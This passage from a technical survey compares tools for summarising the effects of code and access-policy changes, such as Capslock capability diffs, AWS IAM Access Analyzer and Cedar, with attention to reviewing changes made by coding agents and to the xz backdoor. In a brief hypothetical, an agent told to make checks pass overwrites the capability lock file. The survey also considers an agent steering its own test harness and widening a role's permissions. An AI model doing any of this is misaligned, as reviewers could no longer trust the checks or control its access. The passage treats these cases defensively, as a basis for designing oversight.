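Preflight tests package updates. Jandali and colleagues did not test it on changes written by an agent, but agents do update packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. About a quarter (25.5%) were version updates, for which the project's previous version of the package is a natural baseline. Another 45% added a package, so the project has no earlier version to compare and everything the package does is new to the project.

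*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of the 26,760 pull requests it examined introduced a new dependency.

A test before first use may matter more for agents than these numbers suggest, because some tools push agents towards the newest releases. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent from declaring an outdated version and gives it the latest one, which reduces the risk from known flaws. But PyPI advises developers to wait, say three days, before installing a new release, so that others have time to find malware in it. An agent that always installs the latest version loses that protection. Comparing the new version's behaviour with the old one's could replace part of it.

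The method extends to an agent's own code. In the build example, $P_b$ would be the project before the repair, $P_v$ the project after it, and *A* the build command. Running the build from both states in identical containers would show that the repaired build contacts `assets.example.net`. It should also show that a script reads `.env`, because opening a file requires a system call, even though reading an environment variable does not.

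However, Preflight assumes that the application is trustworthy and treats the package as the possible source of harm. When an agent has edited the application, the code that determines what the test exercises is under review too. A harness based on the agent's edited code or the agent's tests would let the agent influence which functions run, so somebody else has to choose them. They could start with the functions that the project used before the agent began, which have a baseline, and add every function that the agent changed. A function the agent has just written has no earlier version to run, so all its effects would appear as new, as they did for DurableTask.

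## Capslock: which privileged operations code can reach

Preflight can report only on code that runs during its test. Capslock, a free tool from Google, reads a program's source code without running it and lists the privileged operations that the code could reach. Google released it in 2023 for Go, a language common in server software. The project's website, *Know what your dependencies can do*, also lists a Java version and an experimental Rust version but none for Python, so Capslock could not analyse `server/upload.py` in the build example.

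### From source code to a list of capabilities

A Go program normally opens files, contacts hosts and starts processes by calling functions in the standard library, the set of packages that comes with the language. Capslock contains a table that assigns capabilities to these functions by package, with separate entries for individual functions that override the package's default. In Google's documentation of the table, the package `os` counts as `OPERATING_SYSTEM` by default, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, counts as `FILES`. The categories are broad. `FILES` covers reading, writing and deleting files as well as changing their permissions, `NETWORK` covers both making outgoing connections and listening for incoming ones, and `EXEC` covers starting other programs.

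Capslock then builds a call graph, which has a point for each function and an arrow from it to every function it may call. Some arrows are hard to draw because Go code can call a method on a value whose exact type is determined at runtime. Capslock uses Variable Type Analysis to estimate which types each variable could hold, and draws an arrow for each possibility.

From each function, Capslock follows the arrows until it reaches a privileged one. If K(*s*) is the capability that the table assigns to a privileged function *s*, the capabilities of a function *f* are

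$$C(f) = \{\,K(s) : f \rightsquigarrow s\,\},$$

where $f \rightsquigarrow s$ means that a chain of calls leads from *f* to *s*. A package has the capabilities of all its functions together. For each capability, the detailed report gives an example path, and it counts separately the calls that the package makes itself and those it makes through a dependency. The machine-readable version adds the file and line number of each call.

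### A one-line change, as text and as a capability

Suppose a company runs a Go server that stores invoices. When an invoice arrives, the function `HandleInvoice` saves it and calls a helper, `archive.Pack`, to compress it. Compression is slow, and an agent asked to speed it up changes one line of the helper:

```
 func Pack(path string) error {
-    return writeZip(path)
+    return ziputil.Compress(path)  // faster on large files
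 }
```

The same file already uses the library `ziputil` to check finished archives, so the change adds no dependency. Inside the library, `Compress` starts a separate compression program. Leaving aside everything else the server can do, the capabilities of `HandleInvoice` are

$$C_{\text{before}} = \{\text{FILES}\}, \qquad C_{\text{after}} = \{\text{FILES}, \text{EXEC}\}, \qquad \Delta^{+} = \{\text{EXEC}\}.$$

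A capability diff of the same change would look roughly like this:

```
example.com/invoices gained EXEC
  server/invoice.go:31   server.HandleInvoice
  archive/pack.go:12     archive.Pack
                         ziputil.Compress
                         os/exec.Command
```

In the text diff, one compression function replaces another, and the comment may well be true. A reviewer would have to open the library's code to learn that the server now starts a program when an invoice arrives. The capability diff shows this, but not which program starts or what the server passes to it. The new path may be reasonable, but the reviewer should still check whether someone who uploads an invoice can influence the command, for example through the file name.

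### Names and comments

Capslock would report the same capability if someone named the function `SafeCompress` and added a comment that a security team had approved it. Comments add no arrows to the call graph, and Capslock identifies a function by its package, whatever its name suggests. The test code in Google's *capslock* (2025) includes a package named `sort`, described as "not really the sort package", to check that the analysis does not confuse it with Go's own. Some Go comments are instructions to the compiler, and these can change Capslock's result, but they also change the program.

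The path in the report includes names chosen by the code's author, `archive.Pack` and `ziputil.Compress`. An author can choose harmless-sounding names for these steps but cannot rename `os/exec.Command`, the standard-library function at the end of the path.

Capslock's own documentation shows how useful the path can be. Google's *Examples* runs Capslock on its own code and attributes the `OPERATING_SYSTEM` capability to calls through the `protobuf` library. The path printed directly above that explanation doesn't include `protobuf`. It leads through Go's tools for loading packages to a function that kills a process. This looks like an honest mistake, and anyone can correct it from the path.

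### A stored baseline in continuous integration

Capslock can compare a package with a report saved from an earlier version. A companion command, Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025), lists the capabilities added between two versions in a project's Git history. A reviewer could run it on an agent's branch and read the result beside the text diff.

git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) builds the comparison into continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on proposed changes. A developer first records the project's current capabilities in a lock file and saves it with the code. Each later check repeats the analysis and fails if it finds a capability that is missing from the lock file. The failure message gives the call path, and on GitHub a warning appears beside the first line of the project's own code in that path. The developers can then remove the call or run `capcheck update`,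 which accepts the new capability by overwriting the lock file.

An agent told to make the checks pass might run the update command, since the failure message suggests it. The check would then pass, although the text diff would still show the altered lock file. The project can avoid this by comparing with the lock file on its main branch, provided the agent cannot change that branch. It could also use `capslock-git-diff`, which needs no stored file.

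By default, the check fails only when capabilities are added, although a strict setting also covers removals. The sample git-pkgs configuration leaves out `FILES`, `NETWORK`, `REFLECT` and `RUNTIME`, on the expectation that most projects will ignore the noisiest capabilities. With those settings, a date-formatting library could gain network access without failing the check, even though Capslock's website gives network access in a date formatter as an example of something that deserves a closer look.

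### How often updates add a capability

A list of capabilities alone does little to distinguish harmful code from harmless code. *Examples* lists the capabilities of a short function that an attacker added to copies of Go projects in August 2022. The function sends the program's environment variables to a server and runs whatever command the server sends back. It has eight capabilities and Capslock itself has seven. They share six, including `EXEC` and `FILES`.

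*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale when it tested detectors on packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. Packj's static detector, which flags sensitive calls with little regard for context, caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones.

McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of version updates to Go packages add a new capability. A project that installs 200 typical updates a year would therefore get fewer than four alarms.

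Most of those alarms would still be false. Suppose that one update in 10,000 is malicious and that malicious updates always add a capability. The tool might then raise nearly 200 alarms per 10,000 updates, only one of them for an attack. A new capability is a reason to read the path, but it is not enough by itself to show that the update is malicious.

Ohm, Pohl and Boes (2023), in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, found new capabilities far more often. They studied packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and used much narrower categories. They counted every built-in module as a capability, such as `fs` for file access, and every global object (a ready-made object that any program can use), such as `Buffer` for handling raw bytes. A finer setting also counts each member of a module or object separately, and `fs` alone has 101.

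The researchers examined the update histories of the 1,000 npm packages that other packages most often depend on. The table shows the share of updates that needed at least one new capability.

| Type of update | Modules and global objects | Individual members as well |
|---|---|---|
| Major (may break existing uses) | 62.5% | 65.9% |
| Minor (new features) | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| Patch (bug fixes) | 14.7% | 20.3% |

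At these rates, 200 patch updates would produce about 29 alarms with the coarser setting and 41 with the finer one. Ohm and colleagues assumed that all these updates were harmless, and concluded that their method would raise too many false alarms even for patches.

The Go and Node.js figures may differ for several reasons. The languages and packages are different, and McClintock and Dethridge do not separate patches from larger updates. Ohm and colleagues also counted any use of a module or object in a package's files, whereas Capslock requires a chain of calls to a privileged operation. But much of the gap probably comes from the categories each study counted. More than half of the minor Node.js updates that needed something new needed only new global objects, and an object like `Buffer` has many ordinary uses.

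The finer setting did no better than the coarser one when the researchers tested both on past attacks involving ten npm packages that had turned malicious. For each package, they blocked every capability that the last harmless version had not used. Both settings stopped the same nine attacks, because the harmful code needed whole modules or objects that were new to the package. The researchers could not trigger the tenth attack. The sample is small, and none of the attackers had to get past this defence.

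A more detailed analysis need not raise more false alarms. *Differential Static Analysis for Detecting Malicious Updates to Open Source Packages* (Froh, Gobbi and Kinder, 2023) looked for unusual changes in behaviour between versions of npm packages. Its method identified every malicious version in the dataset, with an average of 1.4% false alarms on popular harmless packages. *RogueOne* (Sofaer, David and colleagues, 2024) compares how data moves through the old and new versions, and reports better detection with fewer false alarms than other systems. Knowing that a file's contents now reach the network is more useful to a reviewer than knowing that the code uses one more member of `fs`.

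### What the analysis cannot resolve

Capslock reports some paths that never run and cannot follow others. Google's *Caveats* describes the main cases:

| Feature of the code | What happens in the report |
|---|---|
| A branch that never runs | Capslock assumes that it might run, so the report can list capabilities that the program never uses |
| A method that depends on a value's type | The path may include types that never occur there |
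| Reflection, which lets code choose functions while it runs | The report lists `REFLECT` unless the analysis can rule out further capabilities |
| Unsafe code, which bypasses Go's memory protections | The report lists `UNSAFE_POINTER` |
| C or assembly code | The report lists `CGO` or `ARBITRARY_EXECUTION`, but Capslock does not analyse the code itself |
| Another program or a plugin | The report lists the ability to run it, but not what it can do |
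| Files for another operating system | The report omits them unless someone repeats the analysis for that system |

In most of these cases, the report shows that something is missing, so it contains part of its own coverage statement. The omitted files are an exception, because an analysis for Linux does not show what the Windows version can do. The developers of capcheck recommend a separate baseline for each platform a project needs to check. Certain errors in concurrent programs can also cause arbitrary behaviour, and Capslock does not warn about them.

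The unresolved part can be large. Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) compared Capslock with GoLeash, their own tool, which observes Go programs as they run. They tested five large projects, including Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. The programs ran code from 653 packages, and Capslock's call graph did not include 365 of these, typically because the programs reached them through reflection or plugins. But Capslock also analysed 1,056 packages that GoLeash could not observe, because the programs imported them but never used them in the tests.

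Capslock reports the capability `UNANALYZED` for a module that contains code it could not fully analyse. If a module already has this capability and an update adds more such code, a comparison of capabilities may show nothing new. One Go module already has 151 places that Capslock could not fully analyse, according to its page on deps.dev, Google's public database of packages.

### A new use for an old capability

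The same cancellation affects every capability. Suppose the invoice company accepts the faster compression and updates its baseline. A later change makes `archive.Pack` start a shell, with a command taken from the uploaded invoice. This is far more dangerous than starting a compression program, yet

$$\Delta^{+} = \{\text{FILES}, \text{EXEC}\} \setminus \{\text{FILES}, \text{EXEC}\} = \varnothing.$$

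The call graph records that a function can call `os/exec.Command`, but not which program that call would run. Capcheck's finer setting, which compares functions instead of packages, would report a function that newly gained a path to `EXEC`. It would not report this change, because `archive.Pack` already had such a path. A program's capabilities also stay the same if it already uses the network and starts sending passwords to a different host. Preflight could show the new endpoint if its test ran that code.

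McClintock and Dethridge found that 9% of Go packages can reach process execution through a dependency. These packages already have `EXEC` in their baseline, so new code that starts a process for a different reason does not appear as a new `EXEC` capability.

*What's in a Package?* (Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues, 2024) shows how much detail a coarse category can leave out. It counts sensitive operations in Java packages at several levels, from individual calls up to 15 broad capabilities. The package `guice` calls one logging function 35 times, which counts as 35 calls but only one capability. A 36th call would change only the most detailed count. Reporting every such call would again produce too many alarms, and Rahman and colleagues stress that a call alone does not establish a risk.

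Cesarano and colleagues measured how often a package's existing capabilities hide harmful code. They took one package at a time and added code that collects details of the system's configuration and sends them to a remote server. An attack counted as detected only if it needed a capability that the package did not already have. Of the 288 packages that both tools could analyse, Capslock detected the attack in 176 (61%) and GoLeash in 284 (99%).

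The researchers attribute the misses partly to broad categories. For example, Capslock treats reading and writing files as the same capability, while GoLeash separates them. They also found that Capslock sometimes missed capabilities the programs clearly used. However, they checked for false alarms by running GoLeash on the same workload from which it had learned normal behaviour, so false alarms were impossible by design. The experiment therefore shows a benefit of narrower categories but does not measure how many extra alarms they would cause on real updates.

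The choice of baseline made an even larger difference. With a separate list of allowed capabilities for each package, GoLeash detected 98% of 3,265 attacks of five kinds. With one merged list for the whole application, it detected only 32%, because another package had usually already used the same capabilities. A reviewer of the invoice server should therefore check which packages gained `EXEC`, not just whether the server as a whole did. If a maintenance package already starts programs, the server's overall list includes `EXEC` before the agent begins, but the capability is still new for `archive`.

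The damage the new path could do also depends on the permissions of the server's account. Capslock does not read those permissions, so even a package-by-package report would be the same whether the account could read one folder or every file in the company's storage.

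## AWS IAM Access Analyzer: proving whether a policy change grants new access

Access policies determine what a server's account can reach. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, write these policies in the language of its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service. A companion tool, IAM Access Analyzer, can check whether an edited policy allows anything the old one did not. It turns both policies into logical formulas, without making trial requests, and either proves that the edit grants no new access or warns that it might.

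### Why a text diff of a policy misleads

An IAM policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under a condition. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement permits the requests it matches, and a deny statement overrides any allow. Suppose the role `build-runner` from the build example has this policy, in simplified notation:

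```
allow  PutObject  on releases/incoming/*
allow  GetObject  on *
deny   GetObject  on releases/*
```

`PutObject` adds a file, `GetObject` reads one, and the asterisk matches any text. The role can read files in the company's other storage, but in the release storage it can only add files to one folder. The agent repairing the build now edits the last line:

```
-deny   GetObject  on releases/*
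+deny   GetObject  on releases/*  unless from vpc-build
```

Here `vpc-build` is the private network where the builds run. The extra condition narrows the deny statement, so `build-runner` can now read every release file, even though the text diff makes the rule look tighter. Deleting the line would let the role read the files from any network.

A large diff can be just as misleading. Statement order has no effect in IAM, so someone could reorder a long policy, split each statement in three and rename them all without changing what anyone can do.

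Searching policies for suspicious patterns does not reliably show who has access. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) compares two policies for a message queue. Both let any sender post messages if the message comes from one named source. The only difference is that the second policy's condition begins with `ForAllValues:`. That prefix makes the condition true when a request has no source, so the second policy lets anybody post. A search for wildcards would flag both policies, although only the second opens the queue to the public.

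### The permission delta

A request consists of an identity, an action, a resource and some context, such as the network it comes from. If ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of requests that policy *P* allows, the permission delta is

$$\Delta^{+} = [\![P_{\text{new}}]\!] \setminus [\![P_{\text{old}}]\!].$$

The edit grants no new access exactly when this set is empty, or in other words when

$$[\![P_{\text{new}}]\!] \subseteq [\![P_{\text{old}}]\!].$$

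Zelkova, the engine that Backes and colleagues described in 2018, compares policies as formulas, because a single wildcard matches an unlimited number of file names and the possible requests can't all be listed. It represents a policy as "some allow statement matches and no deny statement matches", and passes the comparison to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The formula can contain text patterns and numbers as well as plain logic.

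In the build example, let *a* be the action, *r* the resource and *v* the private network that the request comes from, if any. The role is the same throughout, so the formulas can omit it. The three statements become

$$A_1:\ a = \text{PutObject} \wedge r \in \text{releases/incoming/*}$$

$$A_2:\ a = \text{GetObject}$$

$$D:\ a = \text{GetObject} \wedge r \in \text{releases/*}$$

and the two policies are

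$$P_{\text{old}} = (A_1 \vee A_2) \wedge \neg D,$$

$$P_{\text{new}} = (A_1 \vee A_2) \wedge \neg (D \wedge v \neq \text{vpc-build}).$$

The solver has to find a request that satisfies $P_{\text{new}} \wedge \neg P_{\text{old}}$. Both policies have the same allow statements, so the old denial must have blocked the request and the new one must let it through. The formula simplifies to

$$a = \text{GetObject} \wedge r \in \text{releases/*} \wedge v = \text{vpc-build}.$$

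A request from `vpc-build` to read `releases/v2/app.zip` satisfies the formula, and one such request is enough to show that the edit grants new access. If the agent had only reordered the statements, the solver could prove that the formula has no solution.

Text patterns are the hard part because, with unrestricted wildcards, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. Two standard solvers could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` without also matching `a*b*b*b`, although none does. AWS therefore wrote a third solver for such cases, and Zelkova runs all three at once and takes the first answer. In a sample of one million real questions, Zelkova answered 99% in less than 160 milliseconds.

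Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle. A project that approves policies automatically has to treat "unknown" as a failure, or an unusually complicated policy could be approved without a proof.

### The CheckNoNewAccess function

AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documents the Access Analyzer function that makes this comparison. The caller supplies the existing policy, the new policy and their type, which is either identity (for a user, group or role) or resource (for something like a storage bucket). The function returns a result, a message and a list of reasons. `PASS` means that the new policy allows no new access, but `FAIL` means only that it "might allow new access".

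AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates the check on a policy that let people start and stop virtual machines only if the machine's `Owner` tag matched their user name. The new version lacked that condition, so the check failed. The walkthrough also sets up a pipeline that runs the check on every pull request and posts any failure as a comment, so someone reviewing an agent's change would see the failure before the policy took effect.

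Each reason identifies a statement by its position and its ID, if it has one, but does not give an example of a newly allowed request. In the build example, the statement that grants the new access is presumably `allow GetObject on *`, which the agent did not touch. The reviewer would still have to work out that the narrower denial had exposed the release files. The policy's author chooses the statement IDs, and AWS repeats them in its explanations, so an ID such as `ReadBuildCache` could make an explanation sound harmless. The ID could not change the result from `FAIL` to `PASS`.

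The function tests only for added access, though swapping the two inputs would test for removed access. Zelkova can classify the first policy as less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable. Two policies are incomparable when each allows something the other does not. This happens when a change grants one permission and removes another, and a reviewer should see both the grant and the removal.

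### Reference policies and fixed limits

The "existing policy" can be a reference policy instead of an earlier version, so that the comparison tests a fixed rule. AWS publishes samples. A typical one allows everything and then denies, for instance, permission to change the access policy of one sensitive bucket. The new policy can exceed this reference only by granting the denied permission, so a `PASS` proves that it doesn't grant that permission.

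Comparing a policy with its previous version doesn't flag a dangerous permission that the role already holds, because both versions grant it. A check against a reference policy that excludes the permission fails on every run. The limit also stays fixed as reviewers accept successive changes, provided that the agent cannot edit the reference policy.

A reference policy that denies all storage actions on one bucket produces false alarms, because some of those actions, such as listing all of an account's buckets, do not apply to a particular bucket, and the check does not account for every restriction of this kind. AWS also warns that its sample list of actions that can help someone gain more privileges is incomplete.

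AWS (2024) later added checks for public access and for access to critical resources. These need no second policy:

| Check | What the caller supplies besides the policy | What a `PASS` establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | An earlier version or a reference policy | The new policy allows nothing beyond it |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | A list of actions, resources or both | The policy does not grant the listed access |
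| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | A type of resource | The policy does not make that resource public |

The last check depends on a definition of "public". According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS looks for the trusted accounts, users and networks that a policy refers to, and counts the policy as public if it grants access to anyone outside that small set. In an example from AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update*, the check catches a policy that accidentally opens a message queue to everyone. A reviewer can act on that result without knowing the previous policy.

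### Margrave and Cedar: reports that show the difference

Research on comparing policies by their effects predates Access Analyzer. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) argued that few organisations can write down every rule their policies should obey, but that administrators can often recognise a bad change. The paper's tool, Margrave, lists the requests whose outcome differs between two versions of a policy.

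In the main Margrave example, a university lets faculty assign and view two kinds of grades, internal and external. An administrator adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that only the new policy permits, one for each combination of action (assign or view), grade (internal or external), and whether the assistant is registered as a student. Four involve external grades, which assistants should not handle. An administrator could notice the mistake from this list without having written a rule against it. After the administrator corrects the edit, the list contains only requests involving internal grades.

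Margrave can produce a complete list because it gives each role, action and resource named in a policy its own yes-or-no variable. It stores the two policies as decision diagrams, compact maps from combinations of these variables to outcomes, and merges them into one diagram of changes. The comparison took two milliseconds on a real conference-management system's policy with 50 variables. However, Margrave supports only part of its policy language and leaves out complex conditions. Zelkova covers text patterns and network addresses, but `CheckNoNewAccess` returns much less information about the difference.

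Cedar, a newer AWS policy language for use inside applications, comes closer to offering both. AWS designed it so that a solver could always answer questions about a policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies and reports one of the four outcomes for each combination of user type, action and resource type. In its example, a developer of a photo-sharing application splits one long rule into three shorter ones that appear equivalent. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, which a check for new access alone would have missed. A separate rule that blocks access to private photos now also blocks their owners.

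*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Cedar analyses that return a counterexample when a property fails. The counterexample is a specific request, with the relevant data about users and resources, that shows the difference. Such a request would make a much better report line than a policy statement's number. For the build example, it might read "`build-runner`, from `vpc-build`, can now read `releases/v2/app.zip`". But one request does not show how wide the new access is, so the line should also give the general pattern, `releases/*`, and the access the role had before.

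For each of eight sample applications, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found redundant or ineffective rules in three of the applications.

### What the proof covers

An analysis is sound if a result of "no new access" is always correct, and complete if every alarm matches a request that the new policy allows. Torlak proves both properties for the Cedar analyses, assuming that the solver is correct, and describes Zelkova as "sound but not complete". Zelkova can therefore raise false alarms, which is consistent with the cautious wording of `FAIL`.

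The proof for Cedar applies to a model written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The production service runs a separate version in Rust, which developers test against the Lean model every day. Zelkova's guarantee likewise depends on whether its formulas match how AWS handles real requests. AWS relies on testing and years of use to support that match, rather than a proof of the whole system. Torlak says that AWS now runs Zelkova a billion times a day, up from at most tens of millions in 2018. Such heavy use would probably expose a glaring error, but it is weaker evidence about rare combinations of features.

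AWS's decision to accept a request can depend on more than one policy, so even a perfect model of a single policy is not enough to predict it. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role, `Ace`, that wants to read a bucket, `Photo`, in another account. AWS accepts the request only if `Ace`'s own policy allows it and the bucket's policy grants access to `Ace` or to `Ace`'s account as a whole.

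If the bucket's policy names only the account, AWS still accepts the request from `Ace`, because the account can pass its access on to its roles. Combining two separate Zelkova results would wrongly predict a refusal, because the combined rule requires both policies to allow the request and the bucket's policy does not match `Ace`. Barnett and colleagues built a model that evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for the account. It agreed with the real authorisation software on all of the roughly 1,500 combinations of policies and requests they tested. The tests also exposed two cases that AWS's public documentation had not described properly.

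The same `FAIL` can therefore have very different consequences. An edit to `Ace`'s policy that adds permission to read `Photo` fails the pairwise check whether or not the bucket already trusts the account. If the bucket does, `Ace` gains access immediately. Otherwise, `Ace` gains no access until somebody also edits the bucket's policy.

A `PASS` can also be misleading. If an agent attaches an existing administrator policy to `build-runner`, the role gains all the access that policy grants, but no policy document changes, so there are no two versions to compare. Conditions that depend on tags raise a similar problem. In AWS's example, changing a machine's `Owner` tag changes who can stop it without changing the policy.

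### Role assumption and effective permissions

One newly allowed request can also lead to many others. AWS lets an identity assume a role, which means temporarily acting with that role's permissions. If an edit allows `build-runner` to assume the role `release-admin`, the permission delta contains only the request to assume it. In practice, `build-runner` gains whatever `release-admin` can do, provided that `release-admin` accepts it. If $p \rightsquigarrow q$ means that *p* is *q* or can become *q* through a chain of such steps, then the reviewer would want to compare

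$$E(p) = \bigcup_{q\,:\,p \rightsquigarrow q} \text{Allowed}(q)$$

before and after the change, where Allowed(*q*) is the set of requests that AWS would accept from *q* once it had considered every relevant policy. Even this set is too small if one of the roles can edit policies, because whoever uses that role can grant further access. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* makes the related point that preventing such escalation often requires analysing relationships between resources in different services.

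To compute E(*p*), the tool would need the following for both the old and the new state: the policies on every role and resource involved, the limits set by the organisation, the list of which policies apply to whom, and the rules on who may assume each role. A pull request usually contains only a fraction of this information.

AWS (2025) introduced an analysis that does part of this work. It considers identity, resource and organisation-wide policies together and lists every user and role with access to selected storage and databases. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, a change to any of these policies that alters a listed user's permissions produces a new finding. But the analysis scans resources daily, so a finding may arrive only after an agent has used the access. It also covers only selected resources and, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error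 findings*, returns an error if more than 3,000 users and roles can reach one of them.

An internal Amazon tool based on the model by Barnett and colleagues checks changes to organisation-wide limits before they take effect. It tests whether a change would permit access that should never exist or remove permissions that applications need. The model handles about two million requests a week, and in a sample of one million, 99% took no more than 349 milliseconds. Collecting a complete and current set of policies from before and after a change is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than speed to putting effective permissions in a change summary.

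### All possible requests, but no record of actual ones

Caper and Preflight can report only on code that ran, so they would miss the wider role in the build example unless the build used its new access during the test. Zelkova covers requests nobody has made yet, including ones a test's author would not have thought to try. For the policies it compares, an empty delta is much stronger evidence that a change grants no new access than a test run in which none was used.

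But a permission delta doesn't show what anyone did. If `build-runner` could already read the release files, a script could copy them to another company's server without changing any policy, and `CheckNoNewAccess` would correctly return `PASS`.

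## The xz backdoor: harm with no new port, account or permission

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. The backdoor let its makers run commands on a server without logging in. As far as the published analyses show, it opened no port, created no account and changed no permission, because it acted inside a program that already had full access to the machine. It is therefore a harder test of effect-based summaries than the attacks on LiteLLM or Ultralytics, which contacted new hosts.

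The backdoor came from an account named Jia Tan, and nobody has publicly identified the person or group who ran it. No AI agent ran the account, but coding agents now do the same kinds of work as it did, including small fixes, test files and build scripts.

### Two years of ordinary work, then a changed release

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the account's history from 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. The account was active in the project from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024. In 2022 it mostly contributed code, and in 2023 it did most of the routine maintenance, such as translations, automatic tests and the build system. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by the account across several projects and finds that the early ones appear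 legitimate.

In June 2023 a different account contributed a speed optimisation that the backdoor later relied on. Przymus and Durieux could not establish whether this was part of the plan or a genuine improvement. The optimisation was already part of the baseline when the harmful code arrived in February 2024.

Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the backdoor's code came in two parts. Most of it was in the public repository, inside binary files that looked like the test data a compression library normally has. The other part was a change to the build scripts that extracted the code from those files and inserted it into the finished library. This change was only in the release archive, the packaged source code that maintainers publish and many Linux distributions build from, so anyone who built xz from the repository got a library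 without the backdoor.

The target was sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on Linux servers. It does not use xz itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report its status to systemd, which manages a machine's services. The modified sshd loads a systemd library, which loads xz's library, liblzma. The backdoor then replaced the function in sshd that checks RSA signatures during a login. According to Przymus and Durieux, someone with the right private key could run commands before authenticating.

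Freund noticed the backdoor because logins had become slow. On his machine, sshd took 0.807 seconds to refuse a login that it had previously refused in 0.299 seconds. By then, the affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

### What each line would have shown

Suppose a distribution had computed an effect-based summary of the update from a 5.4-series version to 5.6.0. In the table, "documented" marks facts from the two analyses above, and "inferred" marks conclusions drawn from them about what the summary would have contained.

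| Line | Source repository | Release archive and its build | Installed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | No change (inferred) | No change (inferred) | No change, because the attackers would use the port that sshd already has open (inferred) |
| Permissions | No change (inferred) | No change (inferred) | No change, because sshd already has full privileges (inferred) |
| Credential access | No change (inferred) | No change (inferred) | No change, because the backdoor replaces the login check and needs no password (inferred) |
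| Reachable code | No new path, because the harmful code looks like test data (inferred) | The build runs extra commands that extract code from test files (documented) | Unauthenticated clients can reach command execution (documented), but only an analysis of sshd and liblzma together would find the path (inferred) |
| Net state | New binary test files (documented) | A build script with lines that the repository lacks (documented) | A new version of liblzma, as expected (inferred) |

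The endpoint line is empty because the attackers did not need the server to contact them. Commands could arrive through the same kind of connection as an ordinary login.

The permission line would be correct but badly misleading. sshd normally runs with full privileges because it must start sessions for any user, and the update gave it no more. But the update changed who could use those privileges. In the notation of the previous section, E(*p*) for a stranger with the right key grew from almost nothing to everything sshd could do. Analysing access policies cannot reveal that change, because it happened in the code that authenticates users.

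Reachable code is the most promising line, since a reviewer would want to know about a path from an unauthenticated connection to command execution. Capslock could not have found such a path, because xz is not written in Go. Even a similar tool for C would have missed it, because the harmful part was present in the source code only as data. A list of sshd's capabilities would not have helped either, because sshd starts a shell for every user who logs in, so process execution was already in its baseline.

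A trace of the build would have contained better evidence, because it would have recorded commands that read the test files and altered the build instructions. Freund found that no test in 5.6.0 used those files, so a reviewer who noticed the reads would have had good reason to question them. But a build reads many files, and a report that grouped them by folder, as Caper's does when space runs short, might have shown these only as a count.

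Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered build script, but only among many legitimate differences. *The xz attack shell script* explains that the build-preparation script and its supporting files usually exist only in the archive. The installed machine showed even less, since an xz update is supposed to replace liblzma. Sshd's own file stayed the same because the backdoor altered the program only in memory, each time it started.

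None of the five lines measures time, although a slowdown led to the backdoor's discovery. A summary could add a line for time, but harmless updates also slow programs down, and Freund had seen odd symptoms for weeks before he found the cause. A test run might also have missed the delay. When Freund first started sshd by hand, he saw no slowdown because the backdoor was fully active only under certain conditions.

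### Comparisons of the infected library

A tool like Chainguard's *malcontent* (2025), formerly called bincapz, might have caught the change in the finished library. It scans two versions of a program with more than 14,000 pattern-matching rules, lists the capabilities found only in the new version, and rates each by how characteristic it is of malware. Its documentation demonstrates this on an infected library from 3CX, a maker of telephone software.

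Nobody appears to have published the same before-and-after report for xz. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap et al., 2024) says that malcontent detects the backdoor, but only since its developers updated the rules in response to the attack, so this doesn't show that the earlier rules would have caught it. Several of the researchers work at Chainguard, which develops malcontent, though their results are not favourable to it. In a comparison of successive versions of programs with synthetic Go malware, malcontent found 40% of the harmful cases and Capslock found 60%. Only a third of each tool's alarms were correct. The dataset had ten samples, so the difference between the tools means little.

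People also have to review the alerts that checks like these produce. *Panic! At The Distro*, a summary by Vu, Dunlap and colleagues, reports interviews with seven maintainers from five Linux distributions. Only Chainguard's Wolfi was actively scanning for malware. It blocks a package update that produces a new high or critical alert until somebody judges the alert harmless. Maintainers of the other distributions doubted that scanning was worthwhile and did not know who would review the results.

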